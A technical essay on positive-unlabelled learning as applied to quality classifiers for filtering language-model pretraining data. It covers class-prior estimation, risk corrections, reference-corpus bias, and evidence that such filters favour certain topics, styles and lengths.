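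Under SCAR, accuracy also has a ceiling, which is 1 − π/2 on equal numbers of documents from the two sources. At π = 0.3, this is the 85% calculated earlier for a perfect filter.

Because of this ceiling, a filter's measured accuracy also puts an upper limit on π, the share of the pool that is good. For the reconstructed GPT-3 filter, an accuracy of 91.7% would limit π to about 17% if the two sources counted equally, compared with the 12% calculated earlier from the uneven test set. The reported F1 score of 90.4% supports the lower figure, because with equally weighted sources an accuracy of 91.7% would imply an F1 of at least 90.9%. These limits are calculated from figures published by Gururangan and colleagues, who do not draw this conclusion themselves.

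High accuracy is weak evidence that a filter recognises quality, because it may be using clues about a document's source. If 30% of the web pages had been good, a classifier that recognised good writing perfectly and used only that would have scored about 79% on the same test.

### Corrections

PU learning offers several ways to correct for contamination. Most of them assume SCAR, and several need a value for π.

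Elkan and Noto train a classifier twice. The first run treats all unlabelled examples as negative and gives each a score s. The second run includes every unlabelled example in two copies, a positive one with weight w and a negative one with weight 1 − w, where

w = ((1 − c)/c) · s/(1 − s)

Here c is the share of good examples that are labelled, and the weight is the probability that an unlabelled example is good. Bekker and Davis give a conversion by which (1 − c)/c equals π when the reference corpus and the pool sample are the same size. A page that scores 0.6 in a pool with π = 0.3 then counts as 0.45 of a positive example and 0.55 of a negative one.

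Another approach corrects the training objective. A classifier's *risk* is its average loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. If the developer had labelled good and bad pages, the risk would be π times the average loss on good pages plus 1 − π times the average loss on bad pages. There are no labelled bad pages, but the pool is a mixture of good and bad, so the developer can take the loss on the whole pool and subtract the part that comes from good pages:

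R = π · L₁ + (L₂ − π · L₃)

L₁ is the average loss on reference documents when all are labelled "good". L₂ is the average loss on pool pages when all are labelled "bad", and L₃ is the average loss on reference documents when all are wrongly labelled "bad". The term in brackets estimates the loss from bad pages alone. The full expression is called the *unbiased PU risk* because, if SCAR holds and π is correct, it equals the true risk on average for any fixed classifier.

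Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1, π is 0.3, and a classifier accepts 80% of reference documents and 30% of pool pages. Then L₁ is 0.2, L₂ is 0.3 and L₃ is 0.8. Good pages that the classifier wrongly rejects make up 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the pool, and bad pages that it wrongly accepts make up 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 6%. The true error rate is therefore 12%, which the developer can calculate without labelling any bad pages.

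The subtraction causes trouble with flexible models. A network that memorises its training set can accept every reference document and reject every pool page it has seen. L₁ and L₂ are then 0 and L₃ is 1, so the estimated risk is −0.3, which is impossible for an error rate. Training that minimises the estimate will push the network towards exactly this result. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, prevent this by replacing the term in brackets with zero whenever it is negative:

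R = π · L₁ + max(0, L₂ − π · L₃)

During training, when the term falls too far below zero on a batch of examples, their algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorisation. They tested it on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits, both even and odd. A network trained with the unbiased risk stopped improving on new digits and ended with a higher error than one trained in the ordinary way on 100 positives and 50 labelled negatives. Their version ended with the lowest error of the three. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias disappears quickly as the samples grow.

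Kiryo and colleagues also cite a theoretical result relevant to web filtering. For simple models, the guarantee on the error can be tighter with unlabelled data than with labelled negatives if the unlabelled sample is large enough. With π at 0.3 and an almost unlimited unlabelled sample, a developer would need more than five labelled negatives for every reference document to get a tighter guarantee from ordinary training. The result requires SCAR and the correct π, and it compares guarantees, which may differ from actual errors.

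Bagging needs no value for π. *A bagging SVM to learn from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mordelet and Vert, 2010) describes a method that trains many classifiers, each to distinguish the positives from a different small random sample of the unlabelled data, and combines their results. *A Robust Ensemble Approach to Learn From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014) explains why this helps. Each sample contains different mislabelled positives, so the classifiers make different mistakes, which even out when their results are combined. Bagging therefore addresses the problem of small samples, but it does not undo the compression of scores, because every sample contains about the same share of good pages.

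Teisseyre and colleagues instead change the logistic curve so that scores level off at c rather than approaching 1. They estimate c together with the feature weights during training. On several benchmark datasets, their method predicted the true class probabilities better than treating unlabelled examples as negative or reweighting them.

These corrections don't change the ideal ranking, so if SCAR holds and a flexible classifier has plenty of data, a filter that keeps a fixed share of the pool gains nothing from them. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that the best ranking also stays the same when the estimated labelling propensity is wrong by the same factor for every example. Corrections matter more for simple classifiers, small samples and fixed cutoffs, and for measuring how good a filter is.

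### Why π is hard to estimate

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2023) write in *Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noise Negative Sample Self-correction* that estimating the class prior, π, is often harder than the classification itself. Samples from the reference corpus and the pool give only an upper limit on π. This limit is 1 divided by the highest likelihood ratio of any kind of page, where the ratio is the page's frequency in the reference corpus divided by its frequency in the pool. An estimate based on this limit relies on pages that are common in the reference corpus and rare in the pool, so the pool sample contains few examples from which to measure their frequency.

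The problem is worse when documents contain clues to their source. Suppose a formatting template appears in 10% of the reference corpus but only 0.1% of the pool. The likelihood ratio for this template is 100, so the calculation implies that at most 1% of the pool is good. But half the pool might be good and use other templates. In that case SCAR fails, because good pages with the template were more likely to enter the reference corpus, but we can't detect the failure from the two samples.

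Having people judge a random sample of the pool avoids this problem. If they rate 120 of 400 pages as good, π is about 30%, with a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points. This costs little compared with training a language model. But the formulas work only if the judges mean the same thing by "good" as the developer who chose the reference corpus. For example, a team that picked chatbot instructions as its positives would have to decide whether a well-written news report counts as good.

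### Corrections in practice

Translation researchers have explicitly used PU learning to filter web text. For a 2019 competition, Chaudhary, Tang and colleagues had to select good sentence pairs from noisy web collections of Nepali and Sinhala text with English translations (*Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, 2019). They had clean pairs to use as positives but no confirmed bad ones. Following Mordelet and Vert, they bagged 100 weak classifiers, each trained with two unlabelled pairs for every clean pair. Each classifier took as input a random subset of the scores from other filtering methods.

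After the first round, the team relabelled the training data with the combined classifier, keeping the original ratio of positives to unlabelled pairs, and trained again. Results got worse after the second round.

Chaudhary and colleagues judged each selection by training a translation system on it and computing its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. For selections of a million English words, the best combination of methods made only a tiny improvement on the best single method, scoring 7.49 against 7.37 for Nepali and 7.64 against 7.49 for Sinhala. A combination of all the methods scored 6.17 for Nepali, worse than the best single method. The comparison also does not separate the effect of PU learning from the benefit of combining several scores.

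Some developers of language models use a less formal remedy, in which they use one classifier to clean up the training labels for the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Ultra-FineWeb*, for a dataset of about a trillion English tokens and 120 billion Chinese ones. They trained their first fastText classifier with raw web text as negatives. They then ran it on those negatives and used the pages it classified as positive or negative as training examples for a second classifier. They trained a third in the same way.

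To compare the three, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text selected by each classifier. The table gives the models' average scores on nine English benchmarks and two Chinese ones.

| Training text | English average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.3 | 33.2 |
| First classifier | 44.8 | 34.7 |
| Second classifier | 45.9 | 35.2 |
| Third classifier | 45.7 | 34.7 |

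The first classifier, trained on contaminated labels, produced most of the improvement in English. The second raised the average score by about one more point. Over 40% of that gain came from a single test of common-sense questions, where the score rose from 32.3 to 36.5. Three of the nine English scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Wang, Fu and colleagues conclude that the choice of positive examples matters more than repeated relabelling.

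PU theory suggests why relabelling soon stops helping. Relabelling can reduce contamination by removing good pages from the negatives. But the Ultra-FineWeb classifier used a cutoff of 0.5 and equal numbers of positives and negatives, so under SCAR it would accept any page more likely to be good than the pool average. In a pool where 30% of pages are good (π = 0.3), a page with a 40% chance of being good would become a positive example in the next round, although it is probably bad. Zhu and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate when a classifier is trained on its own labels. Their method starts with the unlabelled examples that are most clearly negative and gradually adds the doubtful ones.

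Wang, Fu and colleagues also tested filters without relying on contaminated labels. They took a nearly finished model with a billion parameters, mixed the text each filter selected into the last part of its training, and checked whether its benchmark scores improved. Each test took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training such a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. *MiniCPM4* describes using the same tests and relabelling to prepare data for a model with 8 billion parameters.

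Relabelling of this kind uses neither an estimate of π nor a corrected risk, and a limited literature search found no pretraining pipeline that uses either. Developers who keep a fixed share of the pool may see little need for these corrections, because good pages among the negative examples would not by themselves change how an ideal classifier ranks pages. The corrections also assume that the reference corpus is a representative sample of good text, so they would not fix ranking errors caused by an unrepresentative one.

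## Reference corpora that do not represent good text

The ranking results so far depend on SCAR, which is doubtful for most filters. When some kinds of good text are more likely than others to enter the reference corpus, even an ideal classifier can misrank pages.

### Propensity times quality

Under SCAR, the *labelling propensity* e(x), a good document's chance of entering the reference corpus, is constant. When it varies, Bekker and Davis give the distribution of the reference corpus as

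p_ref(x) = (e(x)/c) · p(x | good)

where c is the average propensity of all good documents. Applying Bayes' rule as before gives the likelihood ratio

r(x) = e(x) · p / (c · π)

Here p is still the chance that a page with features x is good, and π is the share of pages in the pool that are good. Since c and π are the same for every page, the filter ranks pages by e(x) · p, or propensity times quality. Only relative propensities matter, because doubling the size of the reference corpus doubles both e(x) and c.

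Suppose a pool contains 200 formal and 800 informal pages, the classifier's features record only a page's style, and 90% of the reference corpus is formal.

| | Formal pages | Informal pages |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 200 | 800 |
| Number that are good | 80 | 400 |
| Share of the reference corpus | 90% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Score | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Score if SCAR held | 0.45 | 0.51 |

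A filter that keeps 20% of this pool keeps all 200 formal pages, 120 of them poor, and discards all 400 good informal pages. It keeps 80 good pages, while a random selection of 200 pages would include about 96.

Only 80 of the 480 good pages are formal, so a representative reference corpus would be 17% formal. Formal pages would then score 0.45 and informal pages 0.51, so informal pages would rank first. A much weaker bias than the one in the example would reverse this order, because formal pages rank first whenever their share of the reference corpus exceeds their 20% share of the pool.

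In this example, a good formal page was 45 times as likely to enter the reference corpus as a good informal one. Informal pages are slightly more likely to be good (50% against 40%), but this could only have offset a propensity ratio of up to 1.25. Propensity matters less when pages differ greatly in quality. A spam page with a 1% chance of being good would need 50 times the propensity of an informal page to score as high. A filter with a biased reference corpus can therefore still help remove junk, but its choice among decent pages may depend mostly on propensity. The bias matters more when the filter keeps a small share of pages, because the cutoff is then more likely to fall among decent ones.

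Bekker and Davis show that a biased selection still preserves the ranking if propensity rises with a page's chance of being good, as it would if people picked the most obviously excellent pages most often. The product of the two then rises with that chance too. The ranking fails in the example because propensity depends on style, and the favoured style is not the better one.

### Why the two factors cannot be separated

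Another hypothetical pool has 200 formal and 800 informal pages. 90% of the formal pages and 2.5% of the informal ones are good, which makes 180 good formal pages and 20 good informal ones. If SCAR holds, the reference corpus is again 90% formal.

A developer would have the same training data in both cases, and so would get the same classifier and scores. But 90% of the pages the filter keeps from this pool are good, compared with 40% from the original pool. The developer cannot tell from the two samples which pool they have.

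*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' outcomes, explains the problem through the likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the labels. The likelihood depends on propensity and class probability only through their product, so the fit stays the same if one is scaled up and the other down by the same factor, or if the two functions are swapped. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) make the same point about individual examples in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. If any example can have any propensity, an example may be unlabelled because it is probably negative or because examples like it are rarely picked.

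More data does not help, because the developer would only estimate the same misleading scores more precisely. Better features help in part. Suppose the classifier in the original example could also recognise every poor page. Good formal pages would then score 0.92, good informal pages 0.20 and poor pages 0. A filter that kept the 200 highest-scoring pages would keep no poor ones, but it would keep all 80 good formal pages and only 120 of the 400 good informal ones.

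An outside estimate of π can sometimes show that SCAR is false. In the example, the highest likelihood ratio is 4.5, so π can be at most 22% under SCAR. If people read a random sample of the original pool and judged 48% of it good, SCAR could not hold. Developers could check the 12% limit for the reconstructed GPT-3 filter in the same way.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) offers a formal test for a single, partly labelled sample. The test takes π as known and treats the labelled examples and the highest-scoring unlabelled ones as the positive class. It then repeatedly labels random members of this class and checks whether the real labelled examples look more unusual than the random picks. In the original pool, the presumed positive class would be 42% formal and the reference corpus 90% formal,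 so the test would probably detect the bias, though it would not reveal the propensities.

Methods that allow propensity to vary can also be less accurate and slower to train when SCAR holds. In one of the paper's comparisons, on 5,000 photographs with a constant propensity, such a method classified 71.8% correctly, against 81.0% for a method that assumes SCAR, and took nearly five times as long to train. However, the more flexible method was more accurate on two of the seven datasets.

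### Who writes the reference corpora

For the older filters, propensity depended on who wrote encyclopedias, books and news, and on who voted for links. Gururangan and colleagues reviewed what is known about these people. A relatively small number of people write most of Wikipedia, though anyone can edit it. Its editors have a persistent gender imbalance and are less likely to come from rural areas, which also get less coverage. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and one is Queen Victoria.

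WebText consists of pages from popular Reddit links, so both Reddit's users and the pages' writers shaped it. According to survey figures from 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative.

Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText in place of WebText. In OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 domains supply 75% of the documents. The biggest contributors are British and American news organisations, led by the BBC and the *Guardian* with about 1.5% each. Members of racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but only 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders.

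Published authors are a selected group too. The most common authors in Books3, the e-book collection used in the reconstructed filter, are American and British, and many write romance, mystery or children's books. Gururangan and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

These figures do not measure propensity directly, because that would require comparing the reference corpus with all good text on the web, and nobody knows who writes that text. A few sites may also dominate the pool, in which case the concentration in OpenWebText would partly reflect the web itself. The classifier's only input is the words on a page, so an author's background affects the page's score only if it changes those words.

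Encyclopedias exclude recipes, personal stories and forum answers, however good, so these genres have a propensity close to zero when Wikipedia is the reference corpus. Writing style can also affect a page's score independently of content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores, even for filters trained on judged labels.

Developers can remove some clues that identify a source without indicating quality. When the DCLM team tested Wikipedia as a reference corpus, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", at least one of which appears in 90% of articles, according to *DataComp-LM*. They also extracted their negative examples with a tool that removes more of the menus and other boilerplate. Style is harder to remove than headings or menus because it runs through the whole text, and it may also carry information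 about quality.

### Instruction data and model-written answers

DCLM's reference corpus contains 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and a similar number of explanations from Reddit. Reddit's voters still influence the corpus because DCLM paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest if answers tied. DCLM also required at least three comments, a question score of at least zero and an answer score of at least five.

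A language model wrote most of the answers in OpenHermes. *Olmo 3* describes a reference corpus that adds UltraChat, a set of model-written dialogues, and WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The reference corpus in *MiniCPM4* includes textbook-style passages written by a model.

Synthetic answers were not selected from the good pages in the pool, so e(x) in the formula only measures how much more common certain features are in the reference corpus than in good text generally. A chatbot's habits of phrasing and layout can raise e(x) as much as clarity can. Web pages generated with chatbots may score well for this reason alone. DCLM's results cannot show whether this happens on a large scale, because its pool contains only pages crawled before 2023.

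The same paper directly compares reference corpora. For each one, the team trained a fastText classifier on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples and kept the top 10% of the pool. They then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of the selected text. "Core" in the table is the average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. On MMLU, guessing scores about 25. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the paper with the same model size and training settings.

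| Reference corpus | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The instruction data beat the best of the traditional reference corpora by 3.5 points on the core tasks. All three traditional choices scored below the model trained without a classifier, so selecting the pages that most resembled Wikipedia seems to have hurt performance here. The MMLU scores are too close to guessing to be very informative. DCLM also notes that it could not adequately study how much results vary between training runs, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

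These results are evidence against SCAR. If all the reference corpora were random samples of the same good text, ideal classifiers trained on them would rank the pool the same way. The difference of more than six points on the core tasks suggests that the classifiers selected quite different pages, so at most one of the corpora could be representative.

The winning filter's reference corpus may not represent good text either. It consists of questions with answers, as do many benchmarks, and this similar format could help even without any shared questions. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the advantage. When the team removed text that overlapped with MMLU from the filtered data and did a larger training run, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

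A developer may also bias the reference corpus on purpose. Someone building a chatbot, for example, might want more explanations and fewer novels than a random sample of good text would contain. The score then combines quality with the developer's preference for certain kinds of text, so a low score no longer implies that a page is bad.

### What could separate propensity from quality

If developers knew the propensities, they could correct for them. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis count each labelled example as 1/e(x) positives, where e(x) is its propensity. In the original example, if good formal pages enter the reference corpus with probability 0.45 and good informal pages with probability 0.01, the corpus contains 36 formal and 4 informal documents. Each formal document counts as 1/0.45 good pages and each informal one as 100, which recovers the true totals of 80 and 400. For each labelled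 example, the method also adds a negative example with the negative weight 1 − 1/e(x), which keeps the total number of examples right.

Errors in small propensities have large effects. If the developer put the informal propensity at 0.005, the four informal documents would count as 800 good pages, as many as there are informal pages in the pool. *PUe* (2026), which estimates propensities with a neural network, warns that the error can become large when an incorrect estimate is close to zero. Weighting cannot help if a kind of good page never enters the reference corpus, because there are no examples of it to weight.

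Web filtering does not meet this condition. We know WebText's threshold of three upvotes, but not the chance that a Reddit user finds a good page and posts it. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers a related case in which the developer knows which items users saw, including those they did not mark as positive. For WebText, the closest equivalent would be a record of all submitted links, including the unpopular ones. The method also assumes that, among items with the same features, whether users saw an item is unrelated to how they would judge it. This is doubtful for Reddit, where people post pages because they like them.

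Other methods estimate propensity from the data by restricting the form it can take. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that the parameters can be recovered if propensity and class probability both follow logistic curves with different parameters. The fit depends only on the product of the two curves, so the developer must still decide which one describes quality. There is also no particular reason to expect web text to follow two such curves, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* reports that methods of this kind perform drastically worse when their assumptions fail.

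Bekker, Robberechts and Davis instead let propensity depend on fewer features than quality does. If propensity depended only on topic, for instance, SCAR would hold within each topic, and a classifier could correctly rank medical pages against each other. The developer would also need each topic's propensity to compare pages across topics. According to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), these propensities can be estimated if every topic contains some examples that are certain to be positive.

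Olmo 3's developers rank pages within each of 24 topics, which has a similar effect because any part of the propensity that depends only on topic does not affect the rankings. They have to choose the balance between topics another way. The ranking within a topic is still biased if style affects propensity, as it probably does for most reference corpora.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the labelled positives to differ completely from the positives the developer wants to find. Their method needs two unlabelled pools. The labelled examples must be representative of the positives in the first pool. The second is the target pool, where the positives may be different but the negatives must have the same distribution as in the first. The developer must also know the class prior in each pool.

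One version of the method first uses a PU classifier to estimate the probability that each page in the source pool is negative. It then trains the final classifier to separate the positives in the target pool from the source pages, which are weighted by these probabilities to substitute for a set of known negatives.

In one experiment with newsgroup posts, the positives came from four groups of forums, but the labelled ones came from only two. An ordinary PU method misclassified 28.8% of posts, while the best of Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods misclassified 13.5%. When the labelled positives were representative, the ordinary method had a slightly lower error, 14.1% against 14.9%.

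They also trained on spam from 2005 and tested on spam from 2007, with legitimate emails from different organisations. This broke the assumption of a fixed negative class. With equal class priors, their best method misclassified 25.1% of emails, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary PU method and 0.6% for a classifier trained on labelled emails from 2007. If both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

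For a web filter based on Wikipedia, the source pool might be formal, informative websites. Bad pages on those sites, such as press releases and padded articles, differ from the broken menus and spam comments found elsewhere. Bad text also changes as spammers adapt. Web text therefore probably violates the assumption of a fixed negative class, and the developer would need two class priors instead of one.

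A second labelled sample is the most practical remedy. Ecologists use planned surveys, which record where a species is absent as well as where it is present. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) combines such surveys with ordinary sightings of 36 eucalypt species in southeastern Australia. The sightings were concentrated near the coast and around Sydney. If this bias is the same for every species, surveys of some species can correct the bias in sightings of others.

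Ratings of the reference documents alone are less useful. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* proves that ratings of how likely each labelled example is to be positive can restore the best ranking, even if only their order is right. In the original example, these ratings would have to be 0.4 for formal pages and 0.5 for informal ones, which no one could know from reading only the reference corpus.

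A developer can get this information by having people judge random pages from the pool. In the original example, a sample of 400 pages would include about 80 formal and 320 informal ones. That would be enough to rule out the 36-fold difference in quality that the scores imply under SCAR. It would not reliably show which style is better, because the estimate for formal pages alone would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 4,000 pages, the margins would shrink to about 3 points for formal pages and 2 for informal ones, which would be small enough to show clearly which style is better.

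## What the score rewards in a document

A quality score reflects both how good a page is and how closely it resembles the reference corpus in topic, style, length and genre (news report, poem or product page, for example). To separate these influences, researchers have compared otherwise similar documents that differ in one respect, and checked scores against independent judgements of accuracy and skill. Much of the evidence comes from reconstructions of the GPT-3 filter.

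### Opinion pieces in school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues applied their reconstructed filter to articles from American high school newspaper websites. These articles scored lower than professional news, as expected from a classifier trained on professional writing. To see what affected the score within one genre, they took 10,000 opinion pieces and used a topic model to find groups of words that tend to occur together. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature related to the score when the others stayed the same.

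| Feature | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Trump and the presidential election | +35 |
| Sport | +25 |
| People, women and media | +20 |
| Music | +11 |
| Films | +6 |
| School and college | −4 |
| Christmas, dress and holidays | −6 |
| First- or second-person pronouns | −5 |
| Twice the length | +9 |

Each topic row compares a piece entirely about that topic with one entirely about food. If the estimates held at every length, a restaurant review would need to be about 15 times as long as an election piece to get the same score.

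The regression explains about a third of the variation in scores. The rest could come from anything else in the text, including how well the student wrote. Some of the topic effect could reflect writing skill, since students who write about elections may be more practised writers than those who review restaurants. Gururangan and colleagues chose the features after exploring the data, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than the overall pattern.

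In one of their examples, a profile of a graduating student, with a favourite memory and joking advice to younger pupils, scored 0.001. In another, a report on the American footballer Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign for Nike scored 0.99. The texts differ in topic, genre and tone, so the scores alone do not show which of these mattered.

### Reliable news, graded essays and prize-winning books

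Three further tests used outside standards of quality. In the first, Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considers unreliable. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that score below the same cutoff. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least as large as the one they found would appear by chance about 8.5% of the time (p = 0.085), so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

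With this many articles, the test could have detected even a small difference. The p-value and sample sizes imply that, at any cutoff, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from unreliable outlets may be accurate. But false articles can score well. One that accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. Another, which combined official birth statistics with claims that a global elite wanted to kill off the masses, scored 0.98. Both read like news, and a classifier that counts words and word pairs cannot check their claims.

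The second test used 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), each graded by a human examiner. Test-takers answer a set question, so a writer's interests influence the topic less than they do in a newspaper. The correlation between quality score and grade was 0.12, so grades alone would explain only about 1.4% of the variation in scores. Grade and question together explained 71%.

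Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are had an average score of 0.74. The next-highest average was 0.22, for essays on the future number of cars, and the lowest was 0.04, for essays on whether ideas matter more than facts. Among essays on the same question, those with high grades scored only about 7.5 points above those with low grades. Under GPT-3's random rule, a document with a score of 0.74 has a 12% chance of being kept, compared with 0.2% for one with a score of 0.04.

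Essays answering a question about group travel averaged 0.05. Gururangan and colleagues suggest one reason is that the question tended to draw personal experiences from the writers. This fits the penalty for first-person pronouns in the school newspapers, but it does not explain why the essays on advertising scored so much higher than all the others.

The third test used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction, although some of the prize-winning works came from Books3, which also supplied positive examples for the filter. Poems and scripts are laid out differently from prose and are often shorter, so their low scores probably reflect genre more than literary merit.

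A developer could object that none of these tests covers the filter's main job, which is to separate readable text from menus, spam and broken pages. Nearly all the essays, articles and books were readable. Two filters may agree about junk even if neither is a reliable measure of good writing. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, reports that its quality classifier and another kind of filter largely agreed on which documents were high or low quality. It also reports that boilerplate and miscellaneous content had by far the largest shares of low-quality text.

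The objection is fair, but a strict cutoff on an already cleaned pool keeps some readable pages and rejects others. The evidence from the essays and news articles suggests that a filter like GPT-3's would choose between them mostly by topic and style.

### Changing only the reference corpus

To find out how much of this depends on the reference corpus, researchers need filters that differ only in that corpus. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) built four such classifiers by reusing the code and negative examples of the reconstructed GPT-3 filter and changing only the positive examples.

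The study covers 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. Lucy and her colleagues used these descriptions to sort the sites into 50 topics, then scored one other random page from each site. They tested ten filters: the four classifiers, a set of simple rules, a filter based on a Wikipedia language model, and four programs that detect whether a page is in English.

The table shows what share of each topic's pages a classifier would keep if it kept the top 10% of all pages. A classifier with no topic preference would keep 10% of every topic. The paper lists figures only for the ten topics with the highest shares, so the table marks the others "at most".

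| Topic | Pages linked from Reddit | Pages cited by Wikipedia | Wikipedia | GPT-3 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and media | 32% | 28% | 17% | 27% |
| Writing and books | 20% | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Software and data | 20% | at most 14% | at most 14% | 17% |
| Research and universities | 16% | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| Film production | 16% | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Music | at most 15% | 23% | 21% | 21% |

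Switching the positive examples from Wikipedia articles to pages linked from Reddit nearly doubles the share of news pages the filter keeps and cuts the share of research pages it keeps from 26% to 16%. The web pages are the same, so the differences must come from the positive examples. Lucy and colleagues conclude that such filters may be selecting for topics that fit the reference corpus.

The classifiers agreed more about what to reject. When each removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, all four removed 18% to 21% of pages from sites about homes, and three removed 18% to 22% of pages from cleaning and repair services. Such filtering also affects which occupations and regions the remaining pages come from.

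Topic is still a weak guide to a single page's score. For the four classifiers, regressions on topic, length, region and type of creator explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the topic came from the site's description of its creator, not from the scored page. Pages within a topic can also differ widely. With the GPT-3 mixture as positives, 16% of personal blog pages were in the top tenth of all scores and another 16% were in the bottom tenth.

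### Two filters based on Wikipedia

The score depends on the method as well as the reference corpus. One of the ten filters uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to measure each page's *perplexity*, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Unlike the classifier, this filter uses no negative examples.

Lucy and colleagues ranked the 50 topics by their average score under each filter. The rank correlation between the Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter was only 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The perplexity filter's correlation with a program that detects English was much higher, at 0.86. Both gave low scores to topics such as fashion and online shopping. The researchers read random pages from such topics and found that those with low English scores often listed product names or specifications. A filter can therefore give a topic a low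 score partly because its pages contain lists rather than sentences.

The likelihood ratio offers one explanation for why the two Wikipedia filters disagree. Perplexity depends only on how typical a page is of Wikipedia, while the classifier's score also depends on how common such pages are in the pool. Insurance websites may be an example. Insurance was among the topics the perplexity filter ranked highest, after adjusting for length and other features, but the classifier put 16% of insurance pages in its bottom tenth. These pages may contain fluent, formal sentences that a Wikipedia model predicts well but that are also common across the web. The two filters also represent text differently, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

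### Length as a shortcut

In both the school newspapers and *AboutMe*, longer documents scored higher. Nait Saada and colleagues found the opposite when they used OpenOrca as the reference corpus. Its texts, about three million instructions with answers, are typically shorter than web pages, so the classifier learned to use shortness as a sign of quality.

They first tried to remove this bias by restricting the lengths of the positive examples, but it persisted. It disappeared only when they resampled the negative examples to match the shorter lengths in OpenOrca. The bias did not appear with a different reference corpus, a collection of informative text called KnowledgePile.

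Trimming the positives fails. Suppose, for example, that length is the only difference between the two samples, and the developer removes all short documents from the reference corpus.

| Length | Reference corpus | Pool | Likelihood ratio | Trimmed reference corpus | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 1 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 25% | 0.5 |

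The ratio for medium documents is five times the ratio for long ones both before and after trimming, because trimming raises the shares of the remaining lengths by the same factor. Removing the long documents instead would also fail, because the ratio for short documents would still be three times the ratio for medium ones, and the ratio for long documents would be zero.

Resampling the negatives works because the classifier learns from the difference between the two samples. If the negatives are also 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long, the ratio of the two samples' shares is 1 for every length. Length then doesn't help the classifier tell the samples apart, so the classifier has to rely on other features.

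The same remedy could remove a preference for any feature the developer can measure. For example, if the negatives matched the reference corpus in topic, the classifier would compare medical pages with other medical pages. But matching also removes any information the feature carries about quality. If very short pages are worse on average, a classifier trained on length-matched samples cannot use that fact.

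Developers also have to notice a shortcut before they can remove it, and length is much easier to measure than the encyclopedic style that raised scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test.

Nait Saada and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by using benchmark questions as the reference corpus. They compared embeddings of the questions with those of pages at different score levels. The highest-scoring pages were often not the closest to the questions. They take this as a sign that the classifier may use irrelevant features, but even an ideal classifier could produce this result, because its score also rewards distance from the pool.

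### Genre in newer filters

The newer reference corpora favour different genres. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter like DCLM's scored some well-written, informative pages near zero. This apparently happened because news articles and other texts without a question-and-answer format resemble the web pages used as negatives. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured news over all other topics, so a good news article could score very high or very low depending on the reference corpus.

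For reference corpora made of questions and answers, resemblance may also extend to the format of benchmark tests, a possibility that *Gaperon* (2025) examines.

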